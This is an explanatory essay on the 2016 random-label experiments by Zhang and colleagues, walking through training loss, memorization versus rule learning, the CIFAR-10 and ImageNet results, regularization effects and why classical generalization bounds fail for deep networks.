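# Random-label experiments on neural networks and what equal training loss conceals

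## What a training loss scores and what it leaves open

A random-label experiment tests how well a neural network can fit training data whose labels have no relation to the inputs. Researchers replace the correct labels on a set of images with random ones, then train a network on the result. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this with standard image networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. The networks reached zero or near-zero training error on the random labels, under the same settings that work on real ones. So a network that has memorized the training labels and one that has learned a rule can finish with the same training loss.

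### The number that training lowers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through several layers of multiplication, addition and other simple operations, and produces a score for each possible answer. The right answer for an input is its label, such as "dog" or "truck", or a number such as 0 or 1. The training set is the list of inputs and labels that the builders use to adjust the weights.

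Scores can be any size, so a standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of answer k is

p(k) = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The cross-entropy loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network puts on the right label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.105. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.693, and 0.01 costs 4.605, so the penalty for being confidently wrong is heavy. The training loss is the average of these penalties over all n training examples:

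L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to lower the training loss. It starts from random weights, picks a few training examples, and computes the direction in which the loss on those examples falls fastest. It then moves all the weights a small step in that direction and repeats this with other examples, many thousands of times.

*Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the training loss from the training error, which is the share of training examples on which the network's highest-scoring answer is wrong. People usually care about the error, but it is a poor guide for SGD because a tiny change to one weight usually changes no answers, and so gives no direction to move in. The loss changes smoothly with the weights, so it can provide that direction.

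Training error and training loss can rank networks differently. Suppose two networks each classify the same ten training images, with two possible labels. The first assigns probability 0.6 to the correct label for every image, so its training error is zero and its average cross-entropy loss is 0.511. The second assigns 0.99 to the correct label for nine images and 0.3 for the tenth. Its training error is 10%, but its loss is lower, at 0.129.

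Training error can be exactly zero, but cross-entropy loss can't, because the softmax never gives any answer a probability of exactly 1. Once every answer is right, the loss can still fall without any answer changing. Suppose the right label has score 2 and the only other label has score 0. The loss is 0.127, and doubling both scores lowers it to 0.018. People routinely keep training networks after the training error reaches zero, a stage that *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) calls the "terminal phase of training". Ishida and colleagues instead proposed holding the loss near a small positive value chosen by the user, and they point out that a network trained this way can still get every training label right.

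A low enough average loss guarantees zero training error. If the average over n examples is below 0.693/n, each example's loss is below 0.693, so the model gives every correct label a probability above one half.

When the training loss is above zero, two networks can have the same loss but give different outputs on the training examples, because the loss is an average. For example, a network that assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 to the correct labels of two examples has the same average cross-entropy loss, to three decimals, as one that assigns 0.99 and 0.818. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) defines a stricter comparison than equal training loss, called the "behavioral loss", which is zero only if a second network gives the same outputs as the first on the entire training set.

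### Three procedures that fit the same data

Training loss and training error are computed only on the training set. To measure how the network does on other inputs, developers hold back some examples from the same source, called the test set, and never use them to adjust the weights. Test error is the share of these examples that the network gets wrong. The generalization gap, which Zhang and colleagues call the generalization error, is test error minus training error. When training error is zero, the gap equals the test error.

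A lookup table stores each training input with its label. It returns the stored label for those inputs and a default for any other, where it has no basis for an answer. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses such a table to show how badly a perfect training score can mislead. The task is to predict from color and softness whether a papaya is tasty. Papayas are spread evenly over a square of area 2, and the tasty ones fill an inner square of area 1. The table returns the stored label for any papaya in the sample and 0, "not tasty", for every other. Its training error is zero whatever the sample. But a finite number of stored points has no area, so the table labels a new papaya "not tasty" with probability 1 and is wrong half the time.

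Nearest-neighbor answering stores the same pairs and adds a measure of distance between inputs. For a new input, it finds the closest stored input and copies its label, taking a majority vote if several are equally close. The closest stored input to a training input is that input itself, so the procedure returns the stored label, and training error is again zero as long as no input appears twice with different labels.

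Once found, a rule needs no stored examples because it computes the label from an input feature that many examples share. The right rule also makes no mistakes on the training set.

### Sixteen strings

In this example, the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings, from 0000 to 1111, and the true label is the first bit. The training set contains twelve of these strings, all except 0011, 0110, 1001 and 1100.

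There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to label each of the sixteen strings 0 or 1. The training set fixes twelve of the labels and leaves four free, so 2⁴ = 16 labelings fit the training data perfectly. One of them is the first-bit rule. Of the other fifteen, four are wrong on one unseen string, six on two, four on three, and one on all four. A labeling drawn at random from these 16 labelings has an expected test error of one half.

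The training loss can't distinguish between the sixteen labelings that fit the training set. A network that puts 0.9 on the right label of every training string has a loss of 0.105, whichever of the sixteen it follows. Training it further, until it puts 0.999 on each, lowers the loss to 0.001, but the loss is still the same for all sixteen. With longer strings, far more labelings can fit. There are 1,048,576 strings of twenty bits, so a training set of 1,000 of them leaves 2 to the power 1,047,576 labelings that fit.

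Chan (2020) used a three-bit version in a lecture at Purdue University, with 8 inputs and 256 possible labelings. Six of the labels are known, which leaves four labelings that fit. The known labels follow a neat pattern, one color for an odd number of ones and the other for an even number, and most people will want to extend it to the last two inputs. That may be sensible, but it reflects their preference for neat patterns, since the six labels fit the other three labelings equally well.

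Here is how two of the procedures do on the four unseen strings when the true label is the first bit:

| Unseen string | True label | Lookup table, default 0 | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lookup table gets two of the four unseen strings wrong, a test error of one half. It gets the other two right only because their label happens to be the default. A majority vote among the nearest stored strings, measuring distance by the number of bits that differ, gets all four right. For example, 1001 has four stored strings one bit away: 0001, 1000, 1011 and 1101. Three of them have the label 1, which is the right answer.

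The advantage of nearest-neighbor answering here depends on the true labels. Suppose the split of strings stays the same, but the true label is now 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even. Each unseen string has exactly two ones, so its true label is 0. Every string one bit away has an odd number of ones and is labeled 1, so nearest-neighbor answering gets all four unseen strings wrong. The lookup table gets them right only because its default answer happens to be 0. Both methods still have zero training error.

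So something besides the fit to the training data, called inductive bias, has to pick among the sixteen labelings. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the term for a restriction that someone places on the learner before it sees any data. For example, if the learner may only choose among "copy the first bit", "copy the second bit" and so on, only the correct rule fits all twelve training strings. The term is also used more broadly, as it is in the rest of this discussion, for whatever makes a learner prefer one solution to another that fits the training data equally well. This includes the way SGD moves through the possible weights, which is not an explicit restriction on the learner.

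### Unknown behavior and unknown computation

The loss constrains a network's outputs on the training inputs. It does not directly constrain the outputs on other inputs, or how the network computes any output, including the correct ones. A test set helps check the outputs on other inputs, but not how the network computes them.

Testing on unseen inputs also has limits. In the four-bit example, the four unseen strings are the only ones left, so testing them leaves no input unchecked. A test set of photographs is only a sample, drawn from the same source as the training set. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. Between −1 and 1, the function |x| is identical to a triangle wave that repeats forever in both directions, so no test point from that interval can distinguish them. At x = 1.5, however, |x|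 is 1.5 and the triangle wave is 0.5.

Even testing every input does not determine how the answers are computed. When the true label is the first bit, the rule and nearest-neighbor answering agree on all sixteen strings, but the rule reads only that bit, while nearest-neighbor answering compares the whole string with twelve stored ones. Telling them apart requires inspecting the procedure's internal workings or changing them. For example, nearest-neighbor answering depends on stored entries, which the rule does not have. Erasing the entries for 1000, 1011 and 1101 makes it answer 0 for 1001, because 0001 is then the only stored string one bit away.

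This is also why the word "memorization" causes trouble. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the word has no widely adopted definition and that many papers use it simply to mean fitting the data. In what follows, a memorizing network is one that fits labels it could not have predicted from other examples. This is close to a measure by Feldman, which Wei and colleagues describe as the chance that training gives the right answer on an example when the example is in the training set, minus the chance when it is left out. The measure is useful, but it concerns behavior rather than storage. The lookup table with default 0 stores its entries for 1111 and 0000 in the same way, yet they score differently. The entry for 1111 scores 1 because the table would answer wrongly without it, while the entry for 0000 scores 0 because the default would give the same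 answer.

Real networks have the same freedom, and the simplest case is almost trivial. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) study networks whose task is to return their input unchanged. In the one-dimensional version, the network multiplies its input by one number and then by another, so it succeeds whenever the two numbers multiply to 1. For example, 1 and 1 work, as do 2 and 0.5, or −4 and −0.25. Infinitely many such pairs give the same outputs on every input and the same expected loss. These pairs differ only in how they split one multiplication into two, which is a much smaller difference than the one between a table and a rule.

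Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a more substantial case in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which compares two small networks that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull. Each network computes a pixel's color from its position, so running it over all positions draws the picture, which is its entire behavior. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones to vary further. The second had an equivalent layout but started with random weights, and Kumar and colleagues trained it with SGD to match the first at every pixel. The bred network has left-right symmetry from its early layers and builds both halves of the face from shared parts. In the SGD network, the symmetry appears only at the output, after twelve layers of what the paper describes as patchwork. Changing a single weight in the bred network can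 open the skull's mouth, while a similar change in the SGD network smears the image. This is a toy domain, as the paper acknowledges, and much of the evidence is visual, but the comparison establishes that networks with matching outputs on every input can have very different internals.

Networks with the same outputs can respond differently to further training. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand that computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and trained others of the same size with SGD to fit the same function. They then retrained all of them on only inputs from zero upward, first toward a shallower slope and back again, over twenty rounds. The hand-built network kept its accuracy far better on the negative inputs, which were never used in retraining. It had this advantage only when the slope changed in small steps, and it did worse than the others when the retraining target was a sawtooth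 instead of a new slope. The networks started with practically the same loss, but retraining affected them differently because of how they computed their answers.

The phrase "how a network computes" may not pick out a single thing in a trained network, though its meaning is plain for a lookup table written in code. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks on logic gates, a very simple task, and found many valid descriptions of what the trained networks compute. One possible reason was that training had stopped at a low but non-zero loss, so the networks implemented the gates imperfectly. The paper concludes that training differently may reduce the number of descriptions but probably won't eliminate the problem.

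## The 2016 experiments: design, numbers and limits

Two years before the random-label experiments, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) found that something other than a network's size must keep it from overfitting, which means fitting the training set at the expense of accuracy on new examples. They trained networks with a single hidden layer, the layer between input and output, on the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten categories), and made the hidden layer progressively wider. On MNIST, 32 units (the elements of a layer, each of which computes one number) were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as they added more units, although by the usual reasoning it should have risen, because the extra units gave the network more room to fit accidents of the training set.

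Neyshabur and colleagues also tried to force overfitting. They relabeled the images with the answers of a small trained network, so that a small network could fit the labels exactly, and then changed 5% of the labels at random. With 2,000 training images, test error still fell as the networks grew past the size needed to fit all the training labels. The researchers argued that, for large networks, the vast majority of weight settings with zero training error would do terribly on new images, so the optimization must somehow favor simpler ones. But the 95% of labels left intact still followed a rule that the networks could learn. Zhang and colleagues removed that rule by randomizing all the labels.

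### A test borrowed from statistics

A randomization test checks whether a pattern in data could be due to chance. Suppose ten patients take a drug, ten take a placebo, and the drug group recovers four days sooner on average. A statistician shuffles the "drug" and "placebo" labels among the twenty patients, recomputes the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. If half of the shuffles produce a gap of four days or more, the original gap is no evidence that the drug works, but if only one in a thousand does, chance is a poor explanation for it.

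Zhang and colleagues used a variant of this test, comparing a run on the true labels with a run on random ones and changing nothing else. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so no network can learn from them to do better than guessing on new images. The researchers were surprised that much of the training process still looked the same, since random labels might have been expected to keep the loss from settling or to make it fall much more slowly.

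The comparison also helps check explanations of good test performance. An explanation that depends only on things both runs share, such as the number of weights, can't account for why one network does well on new images and the other doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues' tables give one figure per setting, with no measure of spread, whereas the statistician builds a distribution from thousands of shuffles. The missing spread hardly matters for a gap of 75 percentage points, but it does matter for some of the small differences between settings.

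### Six versions of the data

They altered the labels in some runs and the images in others:

| Version | What changes | Does an image help predict its label? |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Nothing | Yes |
| Partly corrupted labels | Each label becomes a random class with probability p | Yes, but less as p rises |
| Random labels | Every label becomes a random class | No |
| Shuffled pixels | One random rearrangement of the pixels, the same for all training and test images | Yes |
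| Random pixels | A different random rearrangement for each image | Barely, through its mix of pixel values |
| Gaussian noise | Random numbers replace the pixels, with the same mean and variance as the real images | No |

The shuffled-pixel version rearranges the pixels of every picture in the same way. This destroys the layout but keeps the information, because anyone who knew the rearrangement could undo it. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, detect small patterns among neighboring pixels, and the shuffle scatters those neighbors. But the shuffle makes no real difference to a network that connects every pixel to every unit of the first layer, because nothing in its design depends on which pixels are neighbors. The paper by Zhang and colleagues gives only a training curve for this version, so it doesn't show how well the convolutional networks did on new shuffled images.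 Jason Hartford, in his slides on the paper, also remarked that it lacks full results here.

A network can fit the random labels because they stay fixed throughout training, so each image has one answer that the network can store. If the experimenters drew new labels on every pass through CIFAR-10, a network could do no better on average than to give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. Its loss would stay near ln 10, or 2.303, and its training error near 90%.

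### Labels that are right by accident

Each random CIFAR-10 label is drawn uniformly from ten classes, including the true one, so about 5,000 of the 50,000 random training labels are correct by chance. Likewise, a corruption level of 50% leaves about 55% of the labels correct.

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) explain in an appendix to *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* why replacing the random labels that happen to be correct with wrong ones would spoil the experiment. If every label had to be wrong, the label "cat" on a picture would guarantee that the picture doesn't show a cat. A network that had learned to recognize cats could then use that skill to rule out "cat" for every picture of one.

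With three classes, such a network would guess the assigned label correctly half the time instead of a third of the time, even on images it had never seen. With ten classes, it would be right one time in nine instead of one in ten, and it could lower its loss from ln 10 (2.303) to ln 9 (2.197) by spreading its probability over nine labels. In both cases, the network could lower its loss without memorizing. Keeping the random labels that happen to be correct prevents this, because the true class is then exactly as likely as any other.

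### The networks and their settings

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tested two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet. An MLP connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, with no special treatment of neighboring pixels. One MLP had a single hidden layer of 512 units and the other had three such layers. All four networks have many more weights than training images. In a conference talk, Zhang and colleagues gave ratios of 24 weights per image for the one-layer MLP, 28 for AlexNet and 33 for Inception.

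ImageNet is a much larger collection, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. There they used the full-size Inception V3 network.

The researchers trained the CIFAR-10 networks by SGD with momentum, in which each step also carries over part of the previous one. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others, and fell by 5% after each pass through the data. They kept this schedule for random labels and did no new tuning. Unless they say otherwise, the runs with randomized data used no explicit regularization, meaning anything added to training to discourage overfitting.

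### The CIFAR-10 results

These are the accuracies, in percent, without explicit regularization. Batch normalization, which Inception normally includes, rescales the outputs of each layer during training.

| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
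| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception matched every training label, whether the labels were true or random. On new images, it got 85.75% right after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10%, with chance variation of about 0.3 points either way on 10,000 test images, so 9.78% is what guessing would produce.

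Zhang and colleagues write that AlexNet and the MLPs all reach "zero loss" on random labels, which is a little stronger than their table supports. The one-layer MLP's 99.34% accuracy means that it still got about 330 training images wrong. Each wrong answer adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so the average loss can't have been below about 0.005. That is still far closer to zero than one would expect from labels without a pattern.

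In the third and fourth columns, all five networks have perfect training accuracy on the true labels, but their test accuracy ranges from 50.51% to 85.75%. So even without random labels, a network with a perfect training score could still get about half of the new images wrong.

### Did the networks fit random labels "as easily"?

The paper's central finding is that "Deep neural networks easily fit random labels." This is meaningfully weaker than saying that they fit random labels as easily as real ones.

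Some of the evidence supports the stronger phrase. The networks were trained on random labels with the same settings that had been chosen for real labels. Zhang and colleagues report that training time grew "only by a small constant factor". Their chart plots this time against the level of label corruption, and Hartford's slides on the paper put the slowdown at about a factor of three. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective, describes training on real and random labels as taking the same order of magnitude of steps.

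Still, three times as long is a real difference, and on random labels the loss also takes longer to start falling. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because at first the labels have no relation to anything the network computes. But the labels stay the same from pass to pass, so after several passes the network begins to fit them, and then the loss falls quickly. Someone could therefore tell from the whole loss curve which of two Inception networks had the random labels, but might be unable to tell from the final loss alone.

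On ImageNet, the final training accuracy also differed. Without regularization, Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 99.53% on true ones, which means it got about 61,000 images wrong with random labels and about 6,000 wrong with true labels. After training on random labels, its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Fitting more than 1.2 million of 1.28 million random labels is remarkable. Zhang and colleagues thought some tuning would probably have brought the figure to 100%, which is plausible, but they didn't try it. Even if tuning had worked, a network that needs new settings to fit random labels doesn't fit them as easily as real ones. Stephenson and colleagues later had similar trouble when they randomized some of the labels in Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The methods they had used to make networks memorize random labels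 on a smaller dataset didn't fully work on Tiny ImageNet, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

The clearest exception is AlexNet with weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. With this penalty, AlexNet reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with true labels but failed to converge with random ones, so training accuracy alone is enough to distinguish the two in that setting. According to the paper, Inception and the MLPs still fitted the random labels perfectly with weight decay, though it doesn't include those figures.

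So the accurate version is that these networks fit random labels under ordinary settings, more slowly than real ones and sometimes less completely.

### Why noise was easier than photographs

Inception started to fit sooner when the images were random pixels or Gaussian noise than when they were real photographs with random labels. This is counterintuitive, since noise might seem to be the hardest input.

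Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the noise images are farther apart than the photographs. Photographs of the same kind of object resemble each other, and random labeling often gives similar photographs different labels. The network then has to separate images that are close together.

A small calculation illustrates the point. After cropping, each CIFAR-10 image consists of 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1. The squared distance between two such images is

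2 × 2,352 × (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between them. Two images of independent noise have a correlation close to 0, so they are about 69 apart, and this hardly varies from pair to pair. Two photographs with a correlation of 0.9 are only about 22 apart. If chance has labeled one of them "frog" and the other "truck", the network's answer has to change within that shorter distance.

Distance between images would explain the order, because the resemblance between photographs helps a network when similar images share a label and hinders it when they don't. But the calculation doesn't prove that distance is the cause, since a network's first layer may make similar images dissimilar, or dissimilar images similar.

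### From a few wrong labels to all of them

Zhang and colleagues also varied the corruption level p from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10, with Inception, AlexNet and the one-layer MLP. They report that the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, although at p = 1 AlexNet and the MLP again fell slightly short. Test error rose steadily with p, toward the 90% expected from guessing.

At intermediate levels of label corruption, the networks learned enough of the remaining pattern to beat guessing on new images, while also fitting labels that contradicted it. Zhang and colleagues describe the fitting of those labels as "brute-force".

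The steady rise in test error has at least two possible causes. At p = 0.5, the network has fewer correct labels to learn from, which would hurt it even if the mislabeled images were removed. It also has to fit wrong labels on thousands of training images, which may lead it to misclassify similar new images unless it stores each exception in complete isolation. The sweep can't separate the two causes, because raising p changes both. Comparing each corrupted run with a run on only its correctly labeled images would help separate them.

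### What regularization changed

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the networks memorized random labels only because the experiments had switched off regularization, which people normally use. They tried three common methods: weight decay, data augmentation and dropout. Data augmentation alters the training images a little each time, for example by cropping them at random or changing their brightness, but keeps their labels. Dropout sets a random part of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step.

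On CIFAR-10 with true labels, these methods helped only modestly. Random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05% and AlexNet's from 76.07% to 81.22%. Weight decay raised the three-layer MLP's accuracy from 52.39% to 53.35% and lowered the one-layer MLP's from 50.51% to 50.39%. Both MLP differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The choice of network mattered far more. Inception with no explicit regularization beat the best MLP by more than 32 percentage points.

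On ImageNet the effect was larger. These are the accuracies of Inception V3, in percent, with a dash where the paper gives no figure:

| Explicit regularization | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 | – | – |
| Augmentation only | 92.33 | 72.95 | – | – |
| Dropout and weight decay | – | – | 91.18 | 0.09 |
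| Weight decay only | 90.60 | 67.18 | 87.81 | 0.12 |
| None | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization "is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the generalization gap. Whether it's necessary depends on how much accuracy one needs. Without it, the network still classifies 59.80% of new images correctly among 1,000 categories, so something else must account for most of its ability to generalize. But full regularization nearly halves the test error, from 40.20% to 22.16%, an improvement most builders would consider necessary.

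The random-label columns provide the evidence that regularization is not sufficient. Weight decay and dropout lowered training accuracy on random labels by a few points but did not prevent the fit. Arpit and colleagues later found that well-tuned dropout can hinder the fitting of noise with little harm on real data. Augmentation helped most on true labels, but the table has dashes for augmentation with random labels because the paper reports no such run on either dataset. Each altered copy of an image would carry the same random label, so a network would have to fit many versions of each picture instead of one. That should be harder, but the published figures don't show how much harder.

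In the table, the unregularized network trained on random labels had 95.20% training accuracy, higher than the 92.18% of the fully regularized network trained on true labels. Ranking the two by training accuracy would put the random-label network first, even though it does no better than chance on new images.

Zhang and colleagues also tested early stopping, which means ending training before the network has fitted everything it can. On ImageNet with true labels and no explicit regularization, test accuracy peaked at 63.16% and then fell to 59.80%. They used the test set to find the peak, so the gain is somewhat optimistic. They found no gain on CIFAR-10. Removing batch normalization from Inception lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three to four points. All of these effects are much smaller than the difference in test accuracy between real and random labels.

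A much simpler method can also work well when it fits the training data exactly without regularization. Zhang and colleagues used a kernel method, which classifies a new image by summing contributions from the stored training images, each weighted by its similarity to the new one. They solved a set of linear equations to fit every training label exactly. On MNIST the test error was only 1.2%, and regularization did not improve it. On CIFAR-10 the error was 46% when the method compared raw pixels, and 17% when it compared the outputs of a convolutional network with random filters. Regularization lowered the 17% to 15%. Like nearest-neighbor classification, the method stores its training examples and still does well on new ones when its measure of similarity suits the labels.

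### What the authors concluded, and how others received it

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that whatever makes optimization (lowering the loss) easy can't, on its own, explain why networks generalize when the labels are real. Under ordinary settings, SGD brings the training error to near zero even on random labels, where there is nothing to generalize, and the resulting network is useless on new images.

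This seems right to me if "easy" roughly means reaching a low training error in reasonable time. But generalization could still be linked to finer differences in ease, such as the slower start on random labels.

The objection that drew the most attention was that the results should not have surprised anyone. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, quoted in Hartford's slides on Zhang and colleagues, called them "completely unsurprising". There is a good case for his view, because researchers already knew that large networks can represent almost any function, and the networks tested had more than twenty weights per training image. The paper also includes a short proof that a two-layer network with enough weights can fit any labels on a finite set of examples.

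But a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that SGD will find them, let alone in a few times the usual number of steps and with settings chosen for other labels. Only an experiment could show that. The reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, sided with Zhang and colleagues, and the paper won a best paper award at the 2017 conference.

Zhang and colleagues republished the paper in 2021 with a survey of later research but no new random-label experiments. The survey covers attempts to find better theoretical guarantees, work on how the training algorithm favors some solutions, and evidence that a network can fit noisy labels exactly without ruining its performance on new examples. It also notes that the randomization test had become a standard tool in experimental studies of deep learning. The new version defines "effective capacity" more explicitly, as the size of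 the set of models that a training procedure can reach, which may be much smaller than the set the network could represent. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary published alongside it, said that researchers still had no conclusive answer to that question. Several proposed measures had seemed to correlate with good generalization, but a more extensive study had found the correlation weak.

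## Why networks can fit any labels, and what theory made of it

A network needs relatively few weights to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels for n different inputs of d numbers each. Their CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, so 102,352 weights would be enough, less than a tenth as many as in the smallest network they trained. An earlier construction by Livni and colleagues needed on the order of n × d weights, which here would be more than 100 million.

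### The construction on three points

The proof uses ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. The network computes

c(x) = w₁ × max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ × max(a·x − bₙ, 0)

Here a·x reduces an input to one number by multiplying each of its d numbers by a weight and adding the results. These d weights, the n thresholds b and the n output weights w make 2n + d parameters in total.

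The construction starts with an a that maps each input to a different number, and almost any a does this. It then sorts these numbers and places one threshold just below each one and above the previous number. The input with the lowest number therefore activates only the first unit, the next input activates the first two, and so on.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, with a = 1 and thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The units have these outputs:

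| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Let the labels be 1, 0 and 1. At input 1, only the first unit is active, so 0.5 × w₁ = 1 and w₁ is 2. At input 2, the first unit contributes 3 and the second must cancel it, so w₂ is −6. At input 3, the first two units contribute 5 − 9 = −4 and the third must add 5, so w₃ is 10. Each new weight corrects the output at its own input without changing the outputs at earlier inputs, where its unit is off. The same steps therefore work for any labels and any number of inputs.

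For the labels 1, 2 and 3, which follow a straight line, the output weights are 2, −2 and 2. Both networks fit their labels exactly, but the squared output weights sum to 140 in the first case and 12 in the second. So the size of the weights can differ between arbitrary and regular labels even when the fit is equally good.

The second network still hasn't learned the line. It returns 17 for an input of 10, because its output rises by 2 per unit of input beyond the last threshold. A single ReLU unit with threshold 0 and output weight 1 would also fit the three labels, and it would return 10.

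The output weights also depend on the spacing of the inputs. Halving all the inputs and thresholds halves every entry in the table, so the weights must double to give the same labels.

The construction needs 50,000 hidden units for CIFAR-10, one per image. The one-layer MLP had 512, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. Zhang and colleagues also describe a deeper version with k layers of roughly n/k units each.

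### Why the classical bounds become useless

A generalization bound is a theorem that sets an upper limit on the generalization gap, the amount by which a network's error on new inputs exceeds its training error. In classical bounds, the limit depends on the number of training examples and the richness of the model class, which is the set of functions the network can compute under some setting of its weights. The runs on true and random labels used the same number of examples and the same model class, so a classical bound gives both the same limit. Inception's gap on random CIFAR-10 labels was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound of this kind must allow a gap of about that size on the true labels too, which makes it almost uninformative there.

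Rademacher complexity measures richness by how well a class can fit coin flips. For functions h that answer +1 or −1 on inputs x₁ to xₙ, the complexity of a class H is

R(H) = average over σ of the largest value, for any h in H, of (1/n) × (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ))

Each σ is a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expression inside is the share of labels that h matches minus the share it misses, so it equals 1 when h matches them all.

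With three inputs, a class that contains only one function has a complexity of 0, because its matches and misses balance out on average. A class with two functions, "always +1" and "always −1", scores 1 when all three flips agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1/3 otherwise, so its complexity is 0.5. A class that can produce all eight labelings scores 1 every time, so its complexity is 1, the maximum. With 50,000 inputs, the complexity of the two-function class falls to about 0.004, but that of a class that can fit every labeling stays at 1.

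Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the corresponding bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ training error + 2R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

When R(H) is 1, the right-hand side is more than 2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Zhang and colleagues inferred that R(H) is close to 1 from how well their networks fitted random labels. They did not measure it, which would require averaging over many random labelings with two classes.

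Counting only the functions that training reaches doesn't rescue the bound, because in the random-label runs SGD also reaches functions that fit random labels. Adding regularization doesn't reliably exclude them. The last appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper reports random-label runs with data augmentation for Inception on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with flips and rotations, after longer training and a change to one setting.

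The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single input either label but can't give the smaller of two inputs a 1 and the larger a 0. The network in the theorem can label n inputs in every way, so its VC dimension is at least n. The penalty in the bound grows roughly as √(V ln n / n), where V is the VC dimension, and this is already above 1 when V equals n.

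Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm rather than the class. An algorithm is uniformly stable if, for any training set, replacing any one example barely changes the trained network's loss on any input. Training that fits random labels can't be uniformly stable, because changing one photograph's random label from "frog" to "truck" also changes the trained network's answer for that photograph. Uniform stability is a worst case over all data, so it is the same for true and random labels and can't explain the difference between them.

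Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier worked with Yoram Singer to bound the generalization gap of SGD using uniform stability. For networks like these, their bound allowed only a few passes through the data. Weaker definitions of stability do take the labels into account, but Zhang and colleagues note that the weakest is equivalent to bounding the gap itself, and researchers have found it hard to use.

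### Which exact fit SGD finds in a linear model

If the class of functions is too rich to explain good performance, the explanation might be which of those functions training picks. Zhang and colleagues studied this in linear models, where they could work out the answer exactly. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. When there are at least as many features as examples, and no example is a weighted sum of the others, the model can fit any labels, and if there are more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit them.

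If the only training example has features (1, 2) and label 5, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). For a new input (2, 1), these three weight pairs give predictions of 10, 7 and 4.

Loss curvature, how sharply the loss rises when the weights move, can't distinguish good solutions from bad ones here, though researchers often try to use it that way. With squared error, the loss depends only on w₁ + 2w₂, so it rises equally fast around every solution and stays flat along the line that connects them. Zhang and colleagues show that the same holds for linear models in general.

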